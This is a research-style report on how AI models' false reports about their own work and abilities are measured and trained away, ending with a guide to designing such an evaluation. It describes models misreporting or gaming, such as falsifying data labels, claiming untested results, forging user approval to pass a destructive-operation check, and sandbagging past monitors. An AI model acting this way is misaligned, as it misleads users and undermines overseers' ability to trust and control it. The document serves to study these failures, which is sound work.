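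At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, misled the user four times as often as Astra in the coding test and failed ten times as often in the search test. OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonest replies, and ran both tests without the instructions that its products include to prevent such replies. The rates therefore don't measure how often users of those products receive false reports.

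The card also includes results from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. Apollo gave the models a simulated research task about the welfare of AI systems. Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000. When asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated a false claim or failed to correct it, much as o3 had defended its number.

OpenAI also replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks. It kept each earlier conversation fixed, had Sol and Astra each write a new final turn, and used another model to simulate the tools. A monitoring model then flagged misbehaviour. Most flags marked low-severity problems, such as overstated confidence or exaggerated success.

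| Test | What counts | GPT-5.6 Sol's rate relative to GPT-6 Astra's |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks chosen to provoke dishonesty | Misleading final message | 4 times |
| Missing search tool | No acknowledgement in the final message | 10 times |
| Simulated welfare research | Falsified data labels | About 210 times (36% and 0.17%) |
| Replayed internal tasks | Any low-severity flag | 1.4 times (19.46% and 13.62%) |

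The replayed tasks are closest to ordinary use and show the smallest difference. But the flags on these tasks also cover other misbehaviour, so the difference in false reports alone could be larger or smaller.

In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the two new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests. In two of the tests, however, they were more likely to fail to report something that had stopped them from doing the work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, made these omissions much less common. A report that leaves out such a problem can mislead a user even if every sentence in it is true, so a test that looks only for false statements would miss the omission.

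### Anthropic's tests for invented inputs and unfinished work

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same network with different safeguards, includes a much broader test. In about 4,100 sessions per model, an investigator model plays the user, sets up tools and tries to bring out unusual behaviour. A judge model then scores each session on several dozen measures, including these four.

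| Measure | What the judge looks for | Mythos 5.1 compared with recent models |
|---|---|---|
| Input hallucination | Inventing or misstating the contents of files, tool results or earlier messages | Significantly lower |
| False completion claims | Calling a task complete, successful or verified when it is not | Lower |
| Important omissions | Leaving out facts the user would clearly want to know | Broadly similar |
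| Failure to disclose bad or lazy behaviour | Leaving out such facts about the model's own use of tools | Broadly similar |

The scores are averages over all kinds of sessions, including many in which the model had no file to misread or task to finish. So they can't be read as error rates, though they are useful for comparing models.

Anthropic searched records of its models' training to measure how often a model's final report contradicted what the model had done. On a set of tasks the models shared, the search flagged 0.59% of episodes for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.46% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1. The true rates are probably higher, because the search flagged only clear-cut cases.

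These rates also depend heavily on the task. According to a summary of Anthropic's earlier card for Fable 5 by the company Digital Applied (2026), Sonnet 4.6 summarized code dishonestly 65.2% of the time in one test, and Fable 5 did so 4.6% of the time. Sonnet 4.6's rate in that test is about 140 times its rate in the training records, so neither rate is a general measure of how often it gives a false report.

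In its own use of Fable 5.1, Anthropic found that some of the model's false statements went to other software instead of a person. In one case, a destructive operation required the user's explicit approval, and the model supplied a quotation that the user had never written. In another, a second agent refused to post a code review without a direct order from the user. Fable 5.1 started a new agent and gave it instructions in the user's name, claiming that the user had written the review. The user had only typed "post". A check that relies on a model's account of what the user approved can fail when that account is wrong. The model rarely worked around restrictions like these, doing so in less than 0.01% of the outputs that Anthropic monitored.

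A model can also mislead by omitting where its answer came from. Anthropic gave models coding tasks in which the files already contained the solution, for instance in a newer release of the same package. 70.1% of the time, Mythos 5.1 used that solution without telling the user, less often than Claude Opus 5 did. As with the sum copied from a note, the user then has reason to expect the model to fix the next bug too, though there may be no solution to copy.

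### Instructions to assert something false

In the tests above, the models mostly made false reports without being asked to. The MASK benchmark measures whether a model will assert something it does not believe when the user or the system prompt pressures it to. The evaluator establishes what the model believes, then checks whether its reply under pressure contradicts that belief. An honest mistake does not count against the model, because the reply still matches its belief.

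Anthropic ran 904 of these prompts. Mythos 5.1 was honest less often than other Claude models released since Claude Mythos Preview. The decline came from cases where the system prompt steered the model towards false claims, such as the claim that aliens built the pyramids. In its chain of thought, the model identified that claim as false but followed the instruction, partly because it judged the reply "low-harm".

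Mythos 5.1 therefore did better than earlier models at reporting its own work in the audit, but worse on MASK. Both can be true because a model can make fewer false reports unprompted and still be more likely to write one on request. MASK's questions are mostly about the world, so the result doesn't show whether Mythos 5.1 would also misstate its own abilities if told to. For example, a shop might instruct its assistant to tell customers that it has personally checked their orders. The model could treat that as harmless too, although a customer might rely on it.

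An early version of Mythos 5.1 also invented a test result without any such instruction. In a chat where it had no way to run code, it rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and offered two versions. It then reported that the second "wins decisively" in its runs, though it had not run either version. Researchers examined its activations with a natural language autoencoder, a tool that describes activations in words. The descriptions at that point indicated that the model had never run the experiment and was inventing a story about it.

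This is very similar to the o3 case, but with some evidence of what the network represented when it made the claim. If the descriptions are right, the claim was a misrepresentation, not an honest error. But the descriptions could be wrong, and the researchers applied the tool to transcripts their monitoring had already flagged as concerning. The case shows that a false report can occur while the network holds contrary information, but not how often that happens.

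### Doubts about its own reports

Mythos 5.1 often warns people not to trust what it reports about itself. Anthropic had another Claude model interview it on 41 questions about its circumstances, with around 25 interviews per question. In 93.9% of its responses, Mythos 5.1 said it might be answering positively only because of its training, and in 89.8% it said its own reports were unreliable because it lacks strong introspective abilities.

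Anthropic doubts that these warnings come from advanced self-awareness. It suggests that the training data may include discussions of how training could invalidate a model's reports about its welfare. In three longer interviews, researchers let Mythos 5.1 read a draft of the card, and it objected to this passage each time.

The warnings agree with much of the evidence in earlier sections, but a model could learn to repeat them without checking anything about itself. They also appear in about nine out of ten responses, so they do little to help readers tell reliable reports from unreliable ones. The interviews were about the model's situation and feelings, so they don't show whether it expresses similar doubt about its ability to fix a bug.

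### Denying abilities and tools

An assistant with a search tool may tell a user that it cannot browse the web, perhaps because it learned to say so in training. Most models in Ezra and colleagues' experiment made a similar mistake when they predicted that they would refuse requests they then answered.

False denials of ability are harder to find than false claims of success. A log can show that a model didn't run a program it claimed to have run. But if a model says it can't open a file, the user may give up, and the log shows only that the model never tried. Someone has to get the model to attempt the task to show that the denial was false.

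Some tests don't penalise a model for wrongly saying that a tool is missing. A model that apologised for a missing search tool in every conversation would get a perfect score on OpenAI's search test. The test would be more informative if it also included conversations in which the tool worked. According to hugobowne, in *Honesty & Hallucinations*, Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos Preview measured how often the model disclaimed the results of its tools, which is a related problem.

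Tests of factual knowledge deal with both errors by letting the model decline to answer. AA-Omniscience is a set of questions on 41 topics, answered from memory. A correct answer scores 1, an incorrect one −1 and declining 0. Mythos 5.1 declined less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers. Its average score of 0.57 was slightly below that of Mythos 5, but the difference was within the margin of error.

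The average can conceal a change in behaviour, as this invented example for 100 questions shows.

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Declined | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 62 | 8 | 30 | 0.54 |
| Bold | 67 | 13 | 20 | 0.54 |

The bold model gave five more correct answers and five more wrong answers than the cautious one. Which model is better depends on whether a wrong answer is worse for the user than no answer.

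A model might also understate its ability by deliberately performing badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, when instructed to sandbag, could do so without monitors catching it. Anthropic searched 800 transcripts from tests of dangerous biological, chemical and cybersecurity skills for signs that Mythos 5.1 sandbagged without instructions, and found none that would have affected the results. However, graders can detect sandbagging only if it is visible in the transcript, and Astra's success against monitors shows that it may not be.

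Some products contain more than one model, which makes questions about limits harder to answer. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) explains that when Fable 5.2's safeguards block a cybersecurity or biology request, an older model answers instead. In one security test of Fable 5.1, the fallback model, Claude Opus 4.8, handled 95% of the requests that received a valid response. If a user had first asked Fable 5.1 whether it could do the work, its answer could have been accurate about its own abilities but wrong about the product's.

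### Research write-ups and chat logs

A log can show whether a model ran an experiment, but deciding whether the result was good takes more judgement. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method that would match one recently developed by people. The models had not seen the human method. GPT-5.6 Sol's attempt produced 15% of the improvement the human method gives, and Claude Fable 5's produced 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups, which is consistent with the high scores agents forecast for their own finished work.

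Anthropic found a similar weakness in Mythos 5.2 during an exercise on biological risks. According to Anthropic's conclusion, quoted by thezvi, the model was poorly calibrated about novelty and tended to overestimate how new its minor variations on existing work were. Readers would need to know the field to correct for this, so someone who relies on the model to survey the literature could not.

AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* draws on running 16 models as agents. It reports that models rarely state in their chain of thought that they intend to lie and then do so, but they more often tell falsehoods that clearly serve their interests. A monitor that searches the reasoning for an intention to deceive would therefore miss many false reports. Comparing each report with the log would catch more of them.

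*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) examines real conversations from 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. The researchers labelled 391,562 messages with 28 codes, one of which marks a chatbot misrepresenting what it can do. Users may act on such claims in real conversations, unlike in a staged test. But all 19 people had reported harm, so we can't tell from their logs how often other users encounter the problem. Transcripts also seldom record which tools were available, so although a coder can recognise an impossible promise, they often can't tell whether an assistant really searched the web.

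### Developers as their own examiners

OpenAI and Anthropic design most of these tests, run them on their own models and decide which results to publish. Anthropic also used a Claude model, Mythos 5, as the judge in its audit. To check for favouritism, Anthropic has models grade the same transcripts twice, telling them once that Claude wrote the transcripts and once that another company's model did. Mythos 5.1 was the first model since Claude Opus 4.7 to show a clear bias towards Claude, but the bias was 0.1 points on a ten-point scale, too small to explain a large difference between models.

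Gaps in what a developer tests are probably a bigger problem. Anthropic acknowledges that outside evaluators, not its own tests, caught recent incidents of its models misbehaving during cybersecurity evaluations. It also lists several weaknesses in its audit, including limited coverage of very long tasks and of work with several agents. In those conditions, a model has the most unfinished work to report and a user is least likely to check all of it.

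Changes to the tests make it harder to follow progress over time, because a lower rate in a new card is evidence of a better model only if the older model was given the same test. OpenAI published its card for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and by 22 September it had updated some of the alignment tests and added Astra's results on the new versions. Anthropic's training records come from a different mix of tasks for each model, so the rates above use only the tasks the models had in common. Improving a test is still sensible, especially once models do well on the old one.

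### Models that suspect a test

Low rates of false reporting are also less reassuring if the models knew that someone was testing them. In Apollo's tests at one high reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning mentioned the possibility of an evaluation in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment, partly because its reasoning mentioned this possibility so often and partly because Apollo had only three days for testing.

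A model may also suspect a test without mentioning it. Anthropic therefore has an investigator model examine the tested model's internal states, and a judge scores how much suspicion of a test affected what the model did. A score of 6 or more out of 10 means the investigator linked the suspicion to a specific choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Claude Opus 5. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, and that Anthropic therefore considers their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

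cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how suspicion changes the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. The direction is hard to guess. A model that suspects a test might report its work more carefully than usual, so the test would make it look too honest. But OpenAI points out that a model may also behave carelessly because it thinks that nothing in the situation is real. In that case, the test would make it look worse than it is.

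OpenAI's replayed tasks partly test whether Astra improved on Sol because it suspected it was being evaluated. Astra's reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 9.6% of these tasks and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original conversations. When OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model had mentioned one, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so suspicion that the models expressed does not explain the improvement. They may also have suspected an evaluation without mentioning it. The comparison covers serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission, and a model might behave differently when it only has to admit that it never ran the tests.

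## Experiments that train models to describe themselves accurately

Ordinary training rarely compares what a model claims about itself with what it does, so several research groups have built training around that comparison. They run a model on many tasks, record its behaviour, and use the record to determine the correct answers to questions about the model. If a model solves a problem in 3 of 10 attempts, the correct answer to "How likely are you to solve this?" is 30%. Researchers can fine-tune the model on these answers or use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own reports and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Kadavath and colleagues produced their P(IK) measure with an early version of this method.

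### Why an honest probability earns the most

Any single attempt either succeeds or fails, so nobody observes the true probability of success. The reward has to favour the honest probability on average. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* uses a reward based on the Brier score, where c is the stated confidence and Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure:

reward = 1 − (c − Y)².

If the true chance of success is p, the expected reward is

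p × [1 − (1 − c)²] + (1 − p) × [1 − c²] = 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)².

The stated confidence affects only the last term, which is zero when c equals p. Suppose an agent succeeds 30% of the time. The last column gives its expected reward if the penalty is the unsquared difference between c and Y.

| Stated confidence | Expected Brier reward | Expected reward with the plain difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 × 0.99 + 0.7 × 0.19 = 0.43 | 0.34 |
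| 0.3 | 0.3 × 0.51 + 0.7 × 0.91 = 0.79 | 0.58 |
| 0 | 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.70 | 0.70 |

The agent does best by reporting 0.3 under the Brier reward, but under the plain difference it does best by claiming that it will certainly fail.

In practice, the choice of formula may matter less than this suggests. In the same paper's tests on recorded shopping tasks, six confidence rewards, including the plain difference, all gave an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.88, compared with 0.56 for training without a confidence reward. But AUROC measures only ranking, so the result doesn't show that the plain difference produces honest percentages.

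The calculation also treats p as fixed. Training can change how often the agent succeeds, and in one of the experiments below it did.

### Errors that a model makes consistently

In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) investigated what models learn from this kind of training. They gave ten small open-weight models multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic, and measured a model's accuracy on each question as the probability it assigned to the correct option. They trained an adapted copy of each model, with an activation probe attached, to predict the original model's accuracy before any answer was given.

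On topics left out of the training, the untrained models' stated confidence had a correlation of 0.04 with their accuracy, compared with 0.73 for the trained probe's forecasts. The researchers changed both the training and the way they measured confidence, so some of the gain may come from using a probe instead of asking for a number in words.

The forecasts did not always follow accuracy, however. On many questions they followed output consistency, which measures how strongly a model favours one option, right or wrong. For a question with M options, it is

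1 − H / log M,

where H is the entropy of the model's probabilities, a measure of how evenly they are spread. In these invented cases, option A is correct.

| Probabilities for A, B, C and D | Accuracy | Output consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.01, 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.88 |

A forecast based on consistency is the same in the first and last rows, although the model is almost always right in one and almost always wrong in the other.

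This pattern also appeared in medicine. After training on some medical topics, Qwen3.5-9B forecast its accuracy on others. Its forecasts correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81), and they were high for many questions that it reliably got wrong. It never forecast an accuracy below 25%, the chance rate with four options, although its true accuracy was often lower.

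In arithmetic, the forecasts followed accuracy almost perfectly (0.99, against 0.84 for consistency). The arithmetic test questions were much closer to the training questions, because the difficulty level left out of training was between included levels. When Yax and colleagues tested the arithmetic-trained models on science and medicine, the forecasts followed consistency again. Across 38,581 test questions, forecasts followed consistency more closely the further a question was from the training data.

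On questions similar to its training questions, then, a model has learned how often it is right. On other questions, it can judge its accuracy only by how strongly it prefers an answer. Training text contains falsehoods, and a model can prefer a false answer as strongly as a true one. If it has learned the wrong dose of a drug, it will give that dose every time with high confidence, so a user who asks ten times and checks that the answers agree won't catch the error.

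### Training agents to forecast success

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (October 2026) applied this training method to whole tasks. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen agent attempted each simulated household task six times per round of training and stated its confidence with every action. The reward was based on comparing each stated confidence with the final outcome of the attempt, not with whether the latest action was correct, because many different routes can lead to success.

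Across four versions of the reward, calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Much of this drop came from the agent learning how rarely it succeeds. Its average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, and only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful attempts.

There is better evidence that the forecasts became useful. Of the tenth of early steps on which the agent was most confident, 49% belonged to successful attempts before training, and between 56% and 66% did afterwards. The agent also became better at ranking tasks at its first action, before any feedback, with AUROC rising from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70.

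Training did not detectably improve the household agent's ability to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. In a second environment, a text adventure, that ability did improve over the first few steps. The household agent's forecasts could help decide which tasks to give to a person, but are less suited to deciding when to stop an attempt that is going wrong.

In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) first measured how tools affect a model's confidence. They used a small Qwen model and looked only at questions it got wrong in all three set-ups, so lower confidence was always better.

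| Questions | Tool | Confidence without the tool | When prompted to use it | After training to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (facts) | Search | 88% | 90% | 95% |
| HotpotQA (facts) | Search | 86% | 91% | 97% |
| AIME 2024 (maths) | Code | 97% | 92% | 87% |
| AIME 2025 (maths) | Code | 97% | 90% | 88% |
| MATH-500 (maths) | Code | 97% | 91% | 89% |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, while running code made it less confident. Xuan and colleagues suggest this is because a faulty program often produces an error message, while a search usually returns something whether or not it answers the question. But the two tools were tested on questions about different subjects, so the experiment can't show that the tool alone caused the difference.

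They then trained search agents for accuracy and calibration together. One reward gave 1 point for a correct answer and subtracted the squared error of the stated confidence. They designed the other so that no wrong answer could score as high as a correct one. It gave every correct answer at least 1 point and every wrong answer at most 0, and used the stated confidence to adjust the score within each range. These are the results for the smallest model on Natural Questions.

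| Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 43.1% | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Correctness minus squared error | 22.3% | 0.09 | 0.94 |
| Separate ranges for right and wrong | 45.5% | 0.30 | 0.70 |

The second row has by far the best calibration, but the agent answers only about half as many questions correctly. With this reward, accuracy fell in eight of the nine combinations of model and question set. This happens because a correct answer with zero confidence earns 1 − 1 = 0, the same as a wrong answer with zero confidence, so an agent that always reports zero confidence gains nothing by answering correctly.

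Separating the ranges removed this problem and kept the agents' accuracy close to that of agents trained only on correctness. But an error of 0.30 is still large. On the AIME 2024 maths problems, where the agent used code, the same reward reduced the error only from 0.69 to 0.57.

### Reporting the weights behind a choice

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested whether models can report why they choose one option over another. To check the models' reports against known answers, they gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini new preferences. They invented 100 characters, each with one kind of purchase to make, and assigned each character random weights between −100 and 100 for five features of the options.

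Suppose Macbeth is buying a flat and gives ceiling height a weight of 80 and floor area a weight of −40. If flat A scores 0.9 for height and 0.8 for area, its total is 72 − 32 = 40. Flat B, with scores of 0.5 and 0.1, gets 40 − 4 = 36, so Macbeth picks A. The researchers trained the models on 50 such choices per character and never showed them the weights. They then used a further set of choices to estimate the weights the models had adopted, and asked the models for these weights in separate conversations.

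| Reports compared with the weights in use | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, which never learned the preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning from choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After also training on correct reports for other characters | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Ordinary preferences, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary preferences, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

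The figures are correlations. The last two rows cover 100 new characters for whom the models had learned no special preferences, so the improvement extended beyond the artificial weights. The new decisions were still of the same kind, with five numerical features and a request for five weights. Practice with that format may explain some of the gain, and training another copy on shuffled weights would show how much.

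Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected. Learning to choose like Macbeth may also have taught the models to describe Macbeth's tastes without examining how they choose. The results contrast with those of Blandfort and Pawar, whose fine-tuning barely improved models' descriptions of their general tendencies.

### Rewarding faithful explanations

In 2026, several groups trained models directly on whether their explanations were faithful. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) inserted a word or an opinion into a question and checked whether the model's answer changed. In one example, "Jordan stayed late at the office" becomes "Jordan secretly stayed late". If the answer then changes from "to be helpful" to "to take credit", a faithful explanation should mention "secretly".

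Researchers first fine-tuned two models with 8 billion parameters to answer yes or no when asked whether an inserted word had changed their answer. The correlation between these replies and the truth rose from about zero to between 0.54 and 0.66. But when the same models explained their answers, they still did not mention the word's influence, and often wrote that the word had no effect.

Cheah and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to reward the models for mentioning the insertion if and only if it had changed the answer. In the better of the two models, the correlation between mentioning the insertion and being influenced by it reached 0.66 for opinions and 0.54 for inserted words. The skill carried over to new question sets, but training on one kind of insertion barely helped with the other.

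*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) trains a model to state in its reasoning when a planted hint influenced its answer. A second model reads the reasoning and predicts what the first would have answered without the hint. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning to state the hint's influence and is trained on the new version. On one set of logic questions, training raised the share of influential hints that the second model detected from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%.

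The benefit of training depended largely on the kind of influence. Predictions about ordinary related questions, without planted hints, improved by only about 2 points. Training also did little for hints against an option, such as a comment marking it as incorrect. A combined score for detections and false alarms rose from 53% to 57% for these hints, compared with 34% to 72% for hints in favour of an option.

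In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained models to describe their behavior in general rules rather than explain single answers. A model described how it handled a type of request, such as one for hate speech, and earned a reward when the description matched its replies. A separate auditor model used the descriptions to predict which new requests the model would refuse, and the auditor's accuracy rose from 36% to 92%.

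In another experiment, a model learned to imitate flips of named coins with different biases. For some coins, it saw only flips and was rewarded more when the bias it stated made its own flips more likely. On ten coins left out of this training, the fit between the bias it stated and the bias in its own flips rose from R² = 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is a perfect match. A model that had learned the true biases of the other coins did no better on this measure (0.62), although its statements were somewhat closer to the coins' true biases (0.69, against 0.63 for the first model).

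### Does training only produce a better-sounding report?

People who rate explanations can easily reward one for sounding good. The experiments above mostly avoid this by scoring reports against the model's behaviour, so a plausible report that predicts the wrong behaviour gets no reward. The same risk arises when the training target is itself a piece of writing.

*Would this change your answer?* tried both kinds of target. In one version, a model answered yes or no to whether a specified edit to the prompt would change its behaviour, and the researchers ran the edited prompts to get the labels. The trained models did much better on new conversations and on planted hints that the training had not included. They roughly matched the outside judge, Claude Opus 4.8. The larger model's training data came from investigations it had run on itself, so a stronger model's knowledge can't explain its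 gain.

In the other version, the models learned to write full explanations like those of the investigator model. These explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the models confidently named specific edits that often did not matter. This is close to what we would expect if the objection were right. Writing full explanations is also the more useful task, since they can point to a cause the reader had not considered.

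Self-prediction had no advantage in the same paper, which suggests that a model's reports about itself can become more accurate without the model gaining special access to itself. But what a model learns from a record is limited to what the record covers, as the medical questions showed.

### Does training change the behaviour being reported?

A model's self-descriptions and its behaviour come from the same network, so training one can change the other. The search agents that lost half their accuracy are the clearest example. The effect can be subtler when the model gives its explanation before its answer. Hase and Potts give the example of a user who ate their husband's last donut and thinks it was no big deal. Before training, the model called this minor and agreed with the user. After training, it argued that eating the donut was inconsiderate, wrote that it would adjust its response to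 the user's view, and gave the same answer as before. The new explanation is more candid, but the model may also be reaching its answer differently.

Training sometimes aims to change the model's behaviour. The *Position* paper by Pres and colleagues distinguishes training a model's descriptions to match its behaviour from training its behaviour to match its descriptions. The *Self-CTRL* experiments did both, and the model's failure rate on a test of harmful requests fell from 15.0% to 0.5%. An evaluator who knew only that the descriptions and behaviour now agreed could not tell which had changed.

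Labels can also go out of date, as they did when Blandfort and Pawar trained models to predict their own leanings. For example, a model that stops following a hint during training may still be rewarded for reporting that the hint changes its answer. *Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters by training a Qwen model on fixed labels based on its original behaviour. Some of the model's ordinary answers changed during training, despite a penalty for this. Where the old and new behaviour differed, the model's explanations matched the new behaviour in 79% of cases on exam hints, 82% on judgements of everyday disputes and 63% on refusals.

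Without the penalty, the explanations fitted the old behaviour better than the new. Guo and colleagues also copied activations between runs of each model on different prompts, which shifted both its answers and its explanations. The correlation between these shifts was 0.89 in the model trained with the penalty and 0.53 in the model trained without it. This suggests that the model trained with the penalty had come to use some of the same internal information for answering and explaining.

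The studies differ a good deal in how well they guard against the two objections.

| Study | Controls against a better-sounding report | Controls against changed behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Yax and colleagues | Held-out topics; forecasts compared with both accuracy and consistency | Answers came from the original model, which training left untouched |
| *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* | A second agent trained only to state confidence in the right format, which did not improve significantly | Success on household tasks stayed near 20%, but rose from 15% to 26% in the text adventure |
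| Xuan and colleagues | Comparison with a simple rescaling of confidence; a test with live web search | Accuracy measured before and after |
| Plunkett and colleagues | Random weights; separate conversations; the original models as a baseline | Weights estimated from choices made before the training on reports |
| Cheah and colleagues | Equal numbers of influential and harmless insertions; checks for copying and short explanations | None; they did not measure the drift |
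| Hase and Potts | False admissions counted as errors; hints left out of training | A predictor that saw the answer but not the reasoning; accuracy, which fell by 1–2 points |
| Pres and colleagues (*Self-CTRL*) | Held-out coins and requests | Separate training of descriptions and behaviour |
| Guo and colleagues | Explanations compared with old and new behaviour | A penalty for drift; behaviour measured again after training |

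Hase and Potts's extra predictor is a simple control that other studies could adopt. If it improves without seeing the reasoning, the answers themselves have become easier to predict. The gain came from the reasoning in six of eight comparisons and from more predictable answers in the other two, both of which used ordinary related questions.

The second objection applies most strongly to Cheah's results, because the model's decisions may have moved towards the old labels. Guo's experiment makes outdated labels less worrying, but only for training that keeps behaviour roughly the same. Its questions are also about a single cue that the researchers had already identified, whereas a user who asks why an agent abandoned a task has no known cue to ask about.

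## How to build a test that compares claims, performance and reasons

Studies usually test a model's forecasts, its reports or its explanations, and rarely all three on the same tasks. An evaluator can combine these designs to find out whether a model's capability claims are true and whether its stated reasons are the real ones. The test needs tasks with checkable outcomes, a harness the evaluator controls, and enough budget to run every task several times.

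### Choosing the tasks and tools

Suppose a company is considering an assistant for its finance department. The evaluator collects office tasks with a single right answer, such as calculating a firm's revenue growth from an attached report, so that a short program can mark most of them. The tasks should vary in difficulty. New tasks are better than published ones, because a model may have memorised published answers. Every task has the same settings, including a limit of 20 tool calls and a fixed list of tools: web search, a file reader and a code runner.

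For some tasks, the evaluator removes a tool that is required. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, describe a way to find such tools. They ran several models on each task with every tool available and looked for tools that every successful run had used. If one run used search and the file reader, and another used search and code, only search is common to both. They removed the common tools, which gave them 1,036 tasks that should have been impossible. Two people checked 283 of these for substitute tools and found none in 268 (94.7%). The method needs a closed list of tools, because an agent that can find new ones may get around the removal.

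The evaluator should leave the missing tool off the list the model receives, so that the model can discover the gap by reading the list. If a broken tool is listed instead, the model cannot know about the fault in advance, so a high forecast would be a reasonable mistake. Unrelated tools should stay on the list, because an agent without a suitable tool may invent one or misuse an irrelevant one, as *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) points out.

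Broken tools are more useful for testing what a model reports after using them. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), models called a tool that returned nothing usable. Whether they made up a value depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response signalled the failure. Evaluators using broken tools should therefore decide beforehand whether the tools will return an error message.

### Running the test

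1. Write five versions of each task that differ only in wording.
2. Show the model each version in a fresh conversation, together with the tools and limits, and tell it not to start. Ask whether it can do the task, how likely a single attempt is to succeed, and which tools, files or facts it would need. Change the order of these questions between versions.
3. Run each version twice in new conversations, which gives ten attempts per task.
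4. At the end of each run, before the model learns the result, ask what it did and which one item it could not have done without.
5. Choose tasks that the model reliably solves. Remove the item it named and run the task ten more times. Then restore that item, remove one the model did not name, and run the task another ten times.

Five wordings are better than one because repetition removes only some of the error. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, describe a model's score on a question as its ability plus a shift caused by the wording, further shifts caused by the settings and the context, and random error. Running one wording ten times averages out the random error but leaves the wording's effect untouched. If wording shifts the success rate with a standard deviation of σ_w, and a single run has random error σ_r, then with m wordings and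 n runs in total the standard error is

√(σ_w² / m + σ_r² / n).

Suppose the standard deviation is 0.15 between wordings (σ_w) and 0.4 between runs of the same wording (σ_r). Ten runs of one wording give a standard error of 0.20, while two runs each of five wordings, also ten in total, give 0.14. The calculation assumes that the effects of different wordings average out to zero, which Jo and Wilson also need to assume.

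The evaluator checks each account from step 4 against the log. If a tool was missing or broken, the evaluator can sort the account into one of four categories from *Fabrication After Tool Failure*: an honest report, a hedged answer, a fabrication, or a refusal that blames something other than the actual fault, such as a nonexistent policy. Repeating corrupted data or reading missing data as zero counts as fabrication.

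A fabricated report can look like a careful one. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a task about a student's financial aid in which the tool for reading applications was missing. Gemini 3 Flash used a different tool, which returned only whether an exemption was consistent, and then reported its findings "upon reviewing the application details". In a disaster-relief task that also lacked a tool, Claude Opus 4.7 named the missing tool and offered the user three ways to proceed.

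### A worked example with 200 tasks

The numbers in this example are invented. Two models, A and B, are each given 200 tasks. Every tool is present in 150 of them, but the other 50 lack a required tool and the prompt doesn't mention it. Separate runs with the tool restored confirm that both models can normally do those 50. A model "can" do a task if at least 8 of its 10 attempts succeed, and its claim is the answer it gives to most of the five wordings of the question.

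| Claim and result | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims it can, and it can | 108 | 111 |
| Claims it can, but it cannot | 12 | 54 |
| Claims it cannot, but it can | 8 | 3 |
| Claims it cannot, and it cannot | 72 | 32 |

Overclaiming is the share of tasks a model cannot do that it claims it can do, which is 12 / (12 + 72) = 14% for A and 54 / (54 + 32) = 63% for B. Underclaiming is the share of tasks a model can do that it claims it cannot do, which is 8 / (8 + 108) = 7% for A and 3 / (3 + 111) = 3% for B. Someone who has just heard a model say "I can" will care more about the share of such claims that are false, which is 10% for A and 33% for B.

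The tasks with a missing tool account for much of the difference. Each model is unable to do 44 of these 50 tasks. A claims it can do 4 of the 44 and B claims 24, so B often seems to answer without checking its list of tools.

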